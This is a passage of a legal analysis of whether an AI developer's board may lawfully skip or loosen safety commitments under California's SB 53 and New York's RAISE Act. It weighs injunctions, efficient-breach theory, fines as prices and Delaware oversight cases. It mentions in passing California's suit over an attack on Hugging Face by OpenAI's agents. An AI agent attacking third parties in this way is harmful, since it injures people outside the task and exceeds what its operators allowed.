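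A developer would have two objections. The first is that SB 53 says only the attorney general can sue for its penalties. This objection is weak, because that sentence restricts who can collect the penalty and doesn't mention injunctions. The second is that SB 53 expressly offers injunctions to employees who suffer retaliation, which suggests that the legislature left injunctions out of the penalty section on purpose. This objection is stronger, but the savings clause is a good answer to it. So is section 17205, reproduced by Justia, which makes unfair competition remedies additional to those under other state laws "unless otherwise expressly provided".

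The California Supreme Court took a similar view in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Customers had sued under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of a federal banking disclosure law, although Congress had repealed their right to sue under the federal law itself. The court allowed the suit, partly because a clause in the federal law left consistent state laws in force. The same reasoning might let others enforce SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits by some local prosecutors and by people who have lost money or property. A local prosecutor would be the likelier plaintiff, since few people lose money because a company skipped a test.

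In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or "persistent fraud or illegality" in business. Illegal conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, and as persistent if it continues. Continuing to sell a model in breach of the company's framework would probably qualify, though a single late document might not.

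The developer's objection is stronger in New York than in California. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 expressly allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, but the 2026 amendment dropped that provision. A company could argue that the legislature chose to rely on monetary penalties alone. The attorney general could reply that section 63(12) already gave the office this power and the savings clause preserved it. No court has decided the question in either state.

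An injunction ordering a company to follow its framework would also be only as strong as the framework. A judge can easily enforce a promise of outside testing before every release, but would have trouble enforcing a promise of "appropriate" testing. The company might also amend the framework and ask the judge to lift the order.

If the promise is specific, an injunction would change the board's calculation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the fine for intentionally violating an injunction is at most $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately. That is trivial for a large developer, but a California judge can also hold individuals in contempt, and can jail someone who refuses to do what an order requires until they do it. A court may also require a company to give up what it gained. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack seeks both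 an injunction and the surrender of profits, though not for a breach of SB 53. If a court made a developer hand over the profit from an early release, the developer would have no financial reason to release early.

### New York's filing requirement

Starting January 1, 2027, the RAISE Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Each of these developers must also pay its share of the cost of running the new state office that oversees the law.

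The statement gives the developer's business names, addresses and contact people. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

After notice and a hearing, the office can also impose the penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to correct false information. The penalty comes to $365,000 for a full year. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the attorney general can also seek the act's much larger penalties for a missing disclosure statement.

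Unlike a typical license, this doesn't require the developer to prove to the office that its models are safe. But a company without a current statement breaks the law every day that it operates a frontier model in the state, and the attorney general could argue that this is persistent illegality under section 63(12). Filing costs little, and the office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a board would have little to gain by refusing.

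### What the board can lawfully do instead

The simplest alternative is to finish the tests. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. Ordinary compliance should therefore cost such companies little. But in the example, compliance means delaying the release by two months, which may be very expensive. In the meantime, the company can give the model to outside experts, because neither law treats access mainly for evaluation as a deployment. It could also keep selling its older models.

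If the board won't wait, it can amend the framework to promise outside testing before some releases instead of all of them. The framework would still have to describe how the company uses third parties, but neither statute sets a minimum amount of outside testing or requires the state to approve the change. The company would have 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. It could lawfully cite a competitor's upcoming launch as the reason, though that would be embarrassing. A false justification could break the ban on misleading statements.

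Read literally, the 30-day rule might let a board amend the framework, release the model the next day and publish the change weeks later. Until then, the public framework would contain a promise the company had already withdrawn, and the company would have to disclose the change in the transparency report issued with the model or risk misleading people. It can avoid this problem by publishing the new framework before the release, but an amendment doesn't excuse an earlier breach.

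Developers do loosen their safety policies. In April 2025, before either law took effect, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. A clause like this lets a company adjust its requirements in response to a competitor without violating its framework.

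Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to holding back models that passed certain danger thresholds until it had adequate safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. The company argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers continued.

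Anthropic had by then published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so loosening its voluntary policy did not necessarily change the one the law requires it to follow. Other developers could also keep two documents, with their most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and fewer promises in the statutory framework. They would still have to be honest about both, because the law bans developers from making any misleading statement about how they manage catastrophic risk.

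*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that companies' scaling policies are no longer set up to hold back a new model. If so, frameworks may contain few promises so expensive to keep that a board would be tempted to break them.

Amendment works only for duties that the company wrote for itself.

| Duty | Can the company soften it? |
|---|---|
| Particular tests, thresholds and safeguards in the framework | Yes, by amending the framework and publishing a justification |
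| Having a framework that covers all ten topics, and reviewing it every year | No |
| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use | Only the schedule, and New York's office must agree to a change |
| Publishing a transparency report with each new model | No, though a thinner framework may leave less to summarize |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | No |
| Making no misleading statements | No |
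| Running an employee reporting channel (California) | No |
| Filing a disclosure statement (New York) | No |

Both states can accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of their own, but only if they have formally designated that rule. A company could also weaken its incident reporting by amending the part of its framework on how it looks for incidents. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

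A board can amend its company's framework in a single meeting, so the company has little reason to break the framework secretly unless it wants credit for a promise it doesn't intend to keep. Doing so is also when it faces the greatest risk of liability for misleading statements. The incentive is different for incident reports, because the company has no lawful way to excuse itself from a report it would rather not make.

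A company that thinks the law itself is invalid can challenge it in court, and doesn't necessarily have to break it first. The social network X sued California over a law requiring large platforms to report how they moderated hate speech and other controversial content. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A developer could bring a similar case against SB 53, but a court might be more willing to uphold a duty to report on safety practices than a duty to explain opinions about controversial speech. Unless a court blocks SB 53 while the case is pending, the company in the example would still have to finish its testing or amend its framework before releasing the model.

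## Whether a fine is the price of permission to break the law

The argument against the directors in the example assumes that SB 53 imposes a duty. A board that regards the civil penalty as a price might deny this and say that the statute lets companies choose between complying and paying. Or it might accept that the early release is unlawful but say that directors should go ahead anyway, because the company gains more than it loses. These claims need different answers, and the best-known academic defense of profitable lawbreaking makes the second one.

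### The case for breaking rules when it pays

That defense appears in a footnote to *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1982), a law article about hostile takeovers. When a bidder offers to buy a company's shares from its shareholders, the company's managers, who may lose their jobs, sometimes sue to stop the bid on the ground that the merger would violate antitrust law. Easterbrook and Fischel argued that such suits protect the managers and not the public, since the company would benefit from any violation. In their view, shareholders are entitled to the gains from the bid, and managers may not sacrifice those gains to their own idea of the public interest.

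According to the footnote, managers have no general duty to keep the company out of an illegal merger. On this view, the penalty for breaking an economic regulation measures how much the legislature wants companies to sacrifice to comply, so managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". Moon quotes this line in *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) as a rare exception to the usual view.

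The reasoning comes from Becker's economics of deterrence. Suppose a violation does $5 million of harm to other people, and the company always pays a $5 million fine for it. The company will commit the violation only if it gains more than $5 million, which is more than the harm. *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* calls such violations efficient and explains that the state should not try to deter them even if enforcement cost nothing.

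This works only if the fine, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, equals the harm to others. Easterbrook and Fischel also limited their claim to economic regulation, excluding laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*). Much of SB 53 is closer to economic regulation, since publishing a transparency report a week late is not wrong in itself. Skipping a test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons is harder to classify, because the test is meant to prevent mass killing.

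Contract law has a similar and more widely accepted idea, called efficient breach. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to sell a machine for $100,000 to a buyer who values it at $120,000, and a second buyer then offers $150,000. If the manufacturer breaks the first contract and pays $20,000 in damages, the first buyer is as well off as if the machine had arrived, and the manufacturer is $30,000 better off. The most famous statement of this view of contracts comes from an 1897 lecture by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes said that the duty to keep a contract means a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it, "and nothing else". He advised people who want to understand the law to look at it from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of breaking it.

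Holmes used the bad man to help predict what courts will do, not as an example for company directors to follow. The comparison with contracts also fails because a penalty under SB 53 goes to the state, while contract damages go to the person hurt by the breach, and courts try to set them high enough to cover the loss. The people a dangerous model might injure would receive none of the penalty, and they never agreed to take the risk in return for payment.

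### Why most corporate lawyers reject it

Most scholars who believe that companies exist to enrich their shareholders still think they must do so lawfully. Moon describes this as an area of consensus in an otherwise heated debate. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. *Cooperate, Comply, or Evade?*, an article on efficient breach of regulatory law, points out that he also assumed, without much discussion, that executives should obey the law.

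Cynthia Williams, a law professor, objected in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency* (1998) that treating law as a price list leaves out much of what law is for. When a legislature bans something, it has usually judged that companies should not do it, and a company that considers only what breaking the ban would cost replaces the public's judgment with its own. The objection is persuasive for safety rules, but less so for technical rules that could easily have been different, such as a requirement to file a report within 15 days rather than 20.

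Kent Greenfield objects that states charter corporations only for lawful purposes, so an illegal act is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers. The argument, which he published in 2001 according to BC Law Magazine, would let shareholders ask a court to stop an illegal plan. H2O, an open legal casebook, applies the same reasoning to directors, who act outside their authority if they try to authorize illegal activity.

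This is a good answer to Easterbrook and Fischel, who accept that the conduct is illegal and recommend it anyway. A board can't use a power that the company lacks, however profitable the plan is. But the argument doesn't work against a board that thinks paying the penalty makes the release lawful. Whether it does depends on what SB 53 means. The argument may also apply too broadly, since a large company breaks some minor rule almost every day, and few people would say that it exceeds its corporate powers each time it files a form late. This breadth matters less if the only remedy is an injunction, which stops the violation without making the directors pay for it.

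The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law often influence courts, also rejected the price theory. Section 2.01 of its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1992) requires a corporation to act within the law "to the same extent as a natural person", even if this reduces its profit. The official comment, quoted in *Shareholder Police Power* (Uebler, 2008), says that "[w]ith few exceptions, dollar liability is not a 'price'" that a company can properly pay for the privilege of doing wrong. Under this rule, a legislature may weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether to forbid something, but a company may not weigh them again when deciding whether to obey.

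The comment gives the example of a trucking company that earns $5 million to $7 million a year. After proper investigation, the company concludes that it would earn another $400,000 to $500,000 a year if its trucks drove at 75 miles per hour, well above the speed limit, and it tells its drivers to do so. The Institute treats this as a departure from its rule. Calculating carefully is no defense, so a similar calculation in an AI company's board papers would not be a defense either.

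A board would try to fit its case into one of the "few exceptions". Commentators usually list rules that have long gone unenforced, emergencies in which obeying would do more harm than disobeying, and good-faith violations meant to test whether a rule is valid. Ordinary damages for breach of contract can also work as a price. None of these exceptions covers the board in the example, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, a competitor's launch is not an emergency, and the directors are not challenging the law.

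The American Law Institute is now replacing the *Principles*. Its tentative draft, *Restatement of the Law, Corporate Governance* (2022), contains a new section 2.01, which the members approved on May 18, 2022. According to a critical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the section defines a corporation's objective as enhancing its economic value "within the boundaries of the law", so profit-seeking must still be lawful. It is less clear whether the exceptions remain. The new wording lists none, and it omits the comparison with a natural person, which gave an obvious basis for defenses such as necessity. But the old section didn't list the exceptions either, because they were in its comment, so the new wording alone doesn't show that the Institute has dropped them.

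### What the two statutes forbid

The Institute's position assumes that the law has forbidden something. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), an article by the Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter, provides the most useful distinction for assessing the claim that SB 53 merely offers a choice. A price is money that the state charges for doing what it permits, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what it forbids. According to a summary in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, Cooter thought that lawyers tend to see every law as a command and so miss how useful official prices can be, while economists tend to see every law as a price and so forget that some misbehavior should not be for sale.

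People respond differently to prices and sanctions. A factory taxed on every ton of pollution pays a little more if it pollutes a little more, so it weighs the cost of each additional ton against the benefit. With a sanction, the cost jumps once conduct becomes illegal. The jump is usually large enough to keep most people within the law, so they respond more to a change in the legal limit than to a moderate change in the penalty. SB 53 is unusual in letting the developer set much of that limit itself.

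For laws that are hard to classify as setting a price or a sanction, Cooter suggested looking at what the payment depends on. A price usually depends on the harm and not on the payer's state of mind. A sanction is usually heavier for people who meant to do wrong, and it need not vary with the harm. The AI laws have features of both, though most point to a sanction.

| Feature | What it suggests |
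|---|---|
| Developers "shall" comply with their frameworks, and a failure is a violation | Sanction |
| A developer can be liable for breaking its framework without intending to | Price |
| Misleading statements are excused if they were reasonable and in good faith | Sanction |
| The penalty depends on severity, up to the cap | Unclear |
| New York's cap rises from $1 million to $3 million after a first violation | Sanction |
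| Neither law lets a developer pay instead of complying | Sanction |

"Severity" could mean the harm a violation does, which would make the penalty resemble a price, or how blameworthy the company is. A court might well consider both. New York's higher cap for repeat violations is easier to interpret as punishment, because legislatures often punish repeat offenders more heavily, while sellers don't usually triple their prices for returning customers. The findings at the start of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, also call for "mandatory" reporting and say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

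When legislatures want to let companies pay instead of doing what a law requires, they can write that option into the law. Massachusetts requires electricity suppliers to obtain part of their power from renewable sources, but a supplier that falls short can meet its obligation by making an "alternative compliance payment". Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives that option to a developer that skips a promised test.

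A law that says "shall" does not necessarily make it unlawful to do otherwise. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 said that most Americans "shall" have health insurance and imposed a "penalty" on those who did not. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the US Supreme Court upheld the payment as a tax and reasoned that the act need not be read as making it unlawful to go without insurance. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the payment was usually far smaller than the cost of insurance and did not depend on intent to do wrong. A developer could likewise argue that the penalty for breaking a framework is usually far smaller than the cost of following it and does not depend on intent.

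But Roberts was looking for a reading that would make the act constitutional, and a court has no such reason to reinterpret SB 53. Roberts also stressed that the only legal consequence of going without insurance was a payment to the tax agency, made with an ordinary tax return. Officials expected about four million people a year to pay, and Roberts doubted that Congress had meant to make them all outlaws. Under SB 53, the attorney general must sue a particular company over a violation. The violation may also have consequences beyond the penalty, including an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, which a court would have no reason to grant if paying the penalty made the conduct lawful.

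An older tax case is closer to the board's plan. In 1951, trucking companies often ignored Pennsylvania's low weight limit for trucks because obeying it would have made their business uneconomical, and they paid fines when caught. One company, Tank Truck Rentals, tried to deduct its fines as a business expense, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused. The Court held that the fines were punishment, not a toll for using the highways, since a company paid only on the rare occasions when the police detected an overweight truck.

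The directors in the example also intend to pay only if the attorney general sues. If they believed that $1 million was the price of an early release, the company would send the state a check on the day it released the model. Under federal tax law, a company generally cannot deduct penalties it pays a government for breaking the law, so a developer could not deduct the $1 million as it would the cost of a license.

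### Whether $1 million could be an accurate price

Even if a board ignored the wording and treated the penalty as a price, the economic argument would hold only if the price matched the expected harm. The expected harm from one violation is the added chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss.

Take the company that brings in $38 million by releasing its model a week early. For simplicity, assume that the whole amount is a gain to society, that the state always collects the maximum penalty, and that skipping the last week of testing adds some chance of a disaster costing $1 billion.

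| Added chance of disaster | Expected harm | Better choice for society | Company's choice if the price is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | Release | Release |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | Release | Release |
| 1 in 20 | $50 million | Wait | Release |
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | Wait | Release |

A penalty equal to the expected harm would make the company delay release whenever the added chance of harm was above 3.8%. If the penalty is $1 million, the company always releases the model. That penalty equals the expected harm only when the added chance is 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 4,000 if the company has only a one in four chance of paying.

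These figures use the smallest property loss that the law counts as catastrophic. US transportation officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would be a loss of about $13 trillion. A $1 million penalty would cover the expected harm of a violation only if the violation raised the chance of that pandemic by no more than 1 in 13 million.

The penalty may be only part of the price of breaking the law. Both laws preserve other remedies, so people injured by a model could sue the developer, and the prospect of paying damages could also discourage it from taking risks. That deterrent may work for a $1 billion loss, which the largest developers could afford to pay. No developer could pay $13 trillion, and its shareholders would not have to make up the difference, because they can lose no more than they invested. Victims would also have to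 prove that the skipped test made a difference. Economists usually favor requiring precautions in advance when a company could do more harm than it can pay for, and a safety framework is one such precaution.

Cooter's advice to lawmakers also counts against reading the penalty as a price. He recommends prices when officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of an activity is best, and sanctions when they know what conduct they want but cannot measure the harm. Nobody can yet measure the expected harm of releasing a particular model a week early. California did not know exactly what conduct it wanted either, which is partly why it let developers write their own frameworks. But once a developer has promised a particular test, the state has a definite standard to enforce without putting a price on the risk.

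It is harder to dismiss Easterbrook and Fischel's claim that a penalty shows how much sacrifice the legislature wants. By that reasoning, California's $1 million cap would suggest that legislators did not want a company to spend more than that on keeping any single promise. But they cut the cap from $10 million to satisfy opponents, so the cut is poor evidence that they had come to see the harm as smaller.

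Legislators may also have thought a modest penalty sufficient because they expected most developers to keep promises they had written themselves. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* separates people who, like Holmes's bad man, respond only to consequences from people who follow legal rules regardless of them. Living Economics, an educational site, suggests in its account of Cooter that choosing the right standard may matter more than the size of the penalty, because most people obey a reasonable standard. The penalty is too small to deter a bad man, but its size doesn't make it the price of permission to break the law.

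Regulators set fines too low even where harm is much easier to measure. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson studied all civil violations of the Clean Air Act by stationary sources of pollution, such as factories. On conservative assumptions, 36% of violations were profitable even after the company paid its fine, including almost every large one. Atkinson estimated that the Environmental Protection Agency would have to quadruple its penalties to achieve its stated goal of removing the economic benefit of breaking the law. If a fine were the price of permission, these companies would have been right to pollute, especially those with the largest violations. But the agency was trying to remove their profit, so its failure to do so is poor evidence that it had agreed to the pollution.

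### Delivery companies and parking tickets

Delivery companies come closest to buying permission to break the law. In 1994, according to Uebler, the board of United Parcel Service (UPS) allowed its drivers to run up more than $1.5 million in parking tickets in New York City. Drivers in a crowded city often can't find a legal space near a customer, and a ticket may cost less than a late delivery.

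New York City later put the arrangement in writing as its Stipulated Fine Program. A delivery company that joins gives up its right to contest parking tickets and pays a set amount, often lower than the usual fine, for each type of violation. The city avoids thousands of hearings, and the company knows in advance what each type of violation will cost. The set amount is much like a price in Cooter's sense, because it comes from a schedule and does not depend on the driver's state of mind. But the parking is still illegal, and the company pays only when an officer writes a ticket.

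A frontier developer has no such agreement with California or New York. SB 53 has no schedule of fixed fines that a company can accept in advance, and a settlement over one early release would not authorize the next. A double-parked van also holds up traffic for only a few minutes, and the city can see the effect of thousands of tickets and change the fines if streets become too congested. A state could not use trial and error to set the fine for skipping a test that might prevent a pandemic.

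Among the AI laws, New York's $1,000-a-day penalty connected with disclosure statements comes closest to a price for permission to break the law. The amount is known, and an error such as a wrong telephone number in a statement does little harm.

Parking tickets are a problem for the view that directors may never knowingly let their company break the law. Uebler treats civil and criminal violations alike, since either can injure the company. A strict version of that view implies that the UPS board was disloyal every working day that it knowingly let drivers park illegally, a conclusion few judges would want to reach. A judge could avoid it by treating the city's long tolerance of illegal parking as a form of consent, much like the exception for rules that have fallen into disuse. That argument would not help an AI developer, because California has not spent decades tolerating violations of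 safety frameworks.

Another defense is that the tickets did UPS no harm, because it earned more from quick deliveries than it paid in fines. A developer could make the same argument. If an early release brought in $38 million in profit and cost $1 million in penalties, and nothing else went wrong, a shareholder would struggle to show that the company had lost money. The directors might then have nothing to repay, but the release would still be unlawful.

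## Whether small fines make compliance less than mission-critical

A board could accept that paying a penalty doesn't make a violation lawful, and still conclude that SB 53 is too minor for the directors themselves to bother with. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The fines are trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.
2. Because the fines are trivial, the legal risk is trivial.
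3. A trivial legal risk is not mission-critical, so the directors may leave it to the compliance staff.

The first step of the argument is true for the largest developers. The other two depend on what Delaware judges mean by "mission-critical", a term they developed in lawsuits over cancer drugs, airliners and contaminated ice cream.

### The duty to keep watch

In the early 1990s, federal investigators spent four years examining whether employees of Caremark, a health care company, had broken health care law. Caremark eventually paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued its directors for failing to prevent the violations. The two sides agreed to a settlement that gave the company promises of better supervision but no money. The settlement needed approval from the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears corporate disputes without a jury.

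The court's chief judge, Allen (1996), approved the settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* and set out directors' duty of oversight. Allen left the details of the reporting system to the directors' business judgment, and thought that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith. Allen also warned that a failure of oversight was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

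Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and recognized two ways directors can breach the duty. In a no-system case, the directors never set up any reporting to the board. In an ignored-warnings case, they set it up but consciously fail to monitor it.

Courts don't treat a large fine or loss as proof that directors failed to oversee the company. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million because its employees didn't comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering. The shareholders lost because the board had tried to ensure compliance, devoting considerable resources to it and receiving regular reports. Courts have also dismissed oversight claims against the directors of General Motors, after the company's conduct led to fines and customers' deaths, and of Citigroup, after it lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

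### How a risk becomes central

The label "mission-critical" first appeared in the oversight cases in 2019, after a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted the existing shareholders.

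According to the shareholders' complaint, Blue Bell's managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings never mention listeria. The only discussion of sanitation was a report that an outside audit had gone well. The board had no committee on food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it, and had no rule about what managers had to report to it.

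Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that these facts were enough for the suit to go ahead. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell because the company made essentially one product and could thrive only if customers trusted it. The directors pointed to the company's safety manuals and regular government inspections, but Strine answered that these showed only that managers were following standard rules, not that the board had any system for monitoring food safety.

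A few months later, Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, applied the same reasoning to a drug company that had no drugs for sale yet. Clovis was relying on a lung cancer drug in a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year. Its clinical trial rules allowed Clovis to count a patient as responding only after a second scan confirmed that the tumor had shrunk. Its managers told the public that about 60% of patients were responding, but according to a later settlement with the SEC, only 40% had confirmed responses.

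Clovis's board had a compliance committee and discussed the trial at every meeting, so Slights saw little basis for a claim that it had no system for monitoring compliance. But slides shown to the directors labeled the results "unconfirmed", and the directors, many of them experts in the field, did nothing. The trial rules were central because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not approve a drug if its maker had broken them. Without approval, Clovis could not sell its most promising product.

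Clovis had chosen those trial rules from several it could have used, and was then bound to follow them. A frontier developer is in a similar position when it writes a frontier AI framework. Its directors would find it hard to argue that the framework is unimportant just because the company wrote it.

Slights also distinguished business risk from compliance with "positive law", meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations. Delaware courts give directors more leeway when a business risk turns out badly than when they fail to monitor whether the company is obeying the law. Since SB 53 is a statute, a developer's directors can't treat compliance with it as just another business risk.

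*Teamsters v. Chou* (2020) involved a much larger company, the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, with annual revenue of more than $150 billion. A subsidiary ran an illegal program that repackaged cancer drugs. According to Stanford Law School, the board ignored years of warnings, including a subpoena from the Department of Justice. The court considered drug safety central even though the program was a small part of the business. It called breaking laws meant to protect cancer patients "directly inimical to the central purpose" of the company.

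The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. When the board approved the plane in 2011, no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design would affect safety, according to three people at the meeting. The audit committee never discussed the plane's safety in the years before regulators grounded it. After the first crash, the board held an optional call for directors, and in February 2019 it decided to delay its own investigation.

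Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed shareholders to proceed with claims that Boeing's directors had no system for overseeing airplane safety and had ignored warnings about it. Zurn treated airplane safety as mission-critical because Boeing's business depended on it and outside regulators set rules for it. Boeing argued that its board had monitored safety by following the plane's progress through government certification. Zurn did not accept this as safety oversight because the directors had followed certification to learn when they could start selling the plane.

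In all four cases, the judges assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true and decided only that the suits could continue. None of the judges found that the directors had acted in bad faith.

### What the fines had to do with it

The size of a fine does not seem to determine whether a risk is central, because the judges in these cases did not rely on it. Strine did not mention a fine when explaining why food safety was central to Blue Bell. Slights reported Clovis's penalty as background and based the decision on the clinical trial's importance to the company. The penalties in the AmerisourceBergen case were very large, but the court discussed patients when it commented on the company's central purpose.

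| Company | Government penalties | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell | $850,000 from Texas in 2016, then a federal criminal fine of $17.25 million in 2020 | Recall of all products, closed plants and a cash crisis |
| Clovis | $20 million | Failure of its lead drug, and a $142 million settlement with investors |
| AmerisourceBergen | $885 million, criminal and civil | A guilty plea by a subsidiary |
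| Boeing | Aviation safety fines of $6,000 to $13 million | More than $22 billion in costs by 2020, and a criminal charge |

Texas fined Blue Bell less than $1 million, which is the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The federal government fined the company a year after the Delaware Supreme Court's decision, so that fine cannot explain why the court considered food safety so important.

Boeing is the closest comparison for a large AI developer. Between 2000 and 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited it for 20 safety violations, and even the largest fine, $13 million, was about 70 minutes of Boeing's 2018 revenue. A director who used the three-step argument could have concluded that the board could leave airplane safety to the engineers. Zurn said Boeing's board had done roughly that. The shareholders' suit against the board's members and several executives settled for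 $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

Zurn listed the FAA fines as part of Boeing's poor safety record, not as a measure of how much safety mattered. Small fines may even make a director's position worse, because each one is a sign that something is wrong. A board that dismisses a series of them because they cost little may later have to explain why it ignored the warnings.

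The second step of the argument therefore doesn't hold in general, because a fine can be a small part of a company's legal risk. But Boeing's regulator could also ground its planes, and the FDA could keep Clovis's drug off the market. California has no such power under SB 53. A developer that violates its framework may face a court order or an investor lawsuit, but it has no approval to lose. If the violation harms nobody and the developer hasn't misled anyone, its legal risk may be little more than the fine.

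The third step is weaker. In these cases the judges looked at what the rules protected and how closely they were tied to what the company sold. SB 53 covers the safety of a frontier developer's main product. If food safety is central to an ice cream company, preventing a catastrophe seems central to a company whose models could help cause one.

The precedents still leave room for doubt, because all four suits followed a disaster, a failed product or a very large penalty. A law firm's note by Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) places the *Boeing* decision in a series of cases that arose after a "corporate trauma" over product safety. Judges in such cases already know how badly things can go wrong, and they haven't had to decide whether a rule with a small fine is central to a company that has broken it without visible harm.

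Stanford Law School reported that, as of March 2026, no court had applied the mission-critical label to self-improving AI systems and nobody had brought an oversight case about them. No court appears to have applied the label to SB 53 or the RAISE Act either. Delaware judges have been slower to extend it to software than to food, drugs and aircraft.

### The best case for leaving it to the staff

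A more careful board would say that the small fine is only one of several reasons to spend its time and money elsewhere, and that Delaware law lets directors make that choice.

Suppose the head of compliance offers the directors a basic program for $2 million a year and a more thorough one, with outside audits, for $20 million. If they chose the basic program, partly because the expected penalties are low, a court would be very unlikely to second-guess that spending decision. Strine wrote that directors have "great discretion" to design a system that suits their company, and that courts should not judge afterward how well it worked.

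The need to prove bad faith also helps these directors. A director who honestly believes that a $1 million fine means the law is minor has not acted in bad faith, even if the belief is wrong. Shareholders can ask a judge to infer bad faith when a board has made no effort to monitor a central risk, but the inference is much weaker if the directors heard even a short report on SB 53 twice a year and asked a few sensible questions.

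The board might also cite the shareholders' oversight suit over SolarWinds, the software company that the SEC later sued for fraud over its security statement. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates and used it to break into thousands of customers' networks, including those of federal agencies. Security was surely central to a company whose software customers trusted inside their networks. The Court of Chancery nevertheless dismissed the suit in 2022 because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

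According to Stanford Law School, the case suggests that Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor a business risk unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke binding law. That reluctance would help an AI company's directors with dangers that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which fell below the law's reporting threshold. It would help them much less if the company had broken its own framework, because SB 53 makes the framework binding.

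The board's last argument is that a danger can be central even if a particular paperwork duty related to it is not. Preventing a model from helping terrorists build a biological weapon is important, but that doesn't mean directors must check whether the company sent California its quarterly summary on time. Strine gives this argument some support, writing that routine regulatory requirements, "although important, are not typically directed at the board".

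This argument is persuasive for filing dates and lists of a model's intended uses, but less so for reports that a regulator uses to judge whether a product is dangerous. The FDA relied on Clovis's results to decide whether its drug worked, so breaking a rule about how to count and report them was more than a paperwork violation. A report that a developer has lost control of a model is similar, since the state may have no other way to find out.

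| Duty under SB 53 | How central it looks |
|---|---|
| Completing safety tests that the framework promises before release | Very |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Very |
| Telling the truth about catastrophic risk | Very |
| Sending summaries of risks from internal use | Depends on what the company has found |
| Publishing contact details and a model's release date | Barely |

For the duties at the top of the table, the small-fines argument spares a board little work, because a mission-critical duty requires the directors' attention rather than a particular budget. They could meet most of that requirement by giving one committee responsibility for model safety, putting the subject on the agenda every quarter, and telling managers which problems they must report at once, none of which Blue Bell's board had done.

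Patrick Meson, an in-house lawyer at an investment bank, describes the standard for directors as procedural rather than technical. Directors need to make a good-faith effort to supervise how the company relies on a language model, but they don't need to understand how the model produces its answers.

Under SB 53, directors receive employee reports every quarter. These reports give directors some defense against a claim that they had no oversight system, but also leave them more exposed to a claim that they ignored warnings.

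### AI specialists and diversified companies

Anthropic, like Blue Bell and Clovis, depends on one kind of product. It sells access to its models and tools built on them, so a law about the safety of those models covers nearly everything it does. OpenAI is in much the same position. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so its directors could say that frontier AI is one large risk among many, along with privacy and antitrust.

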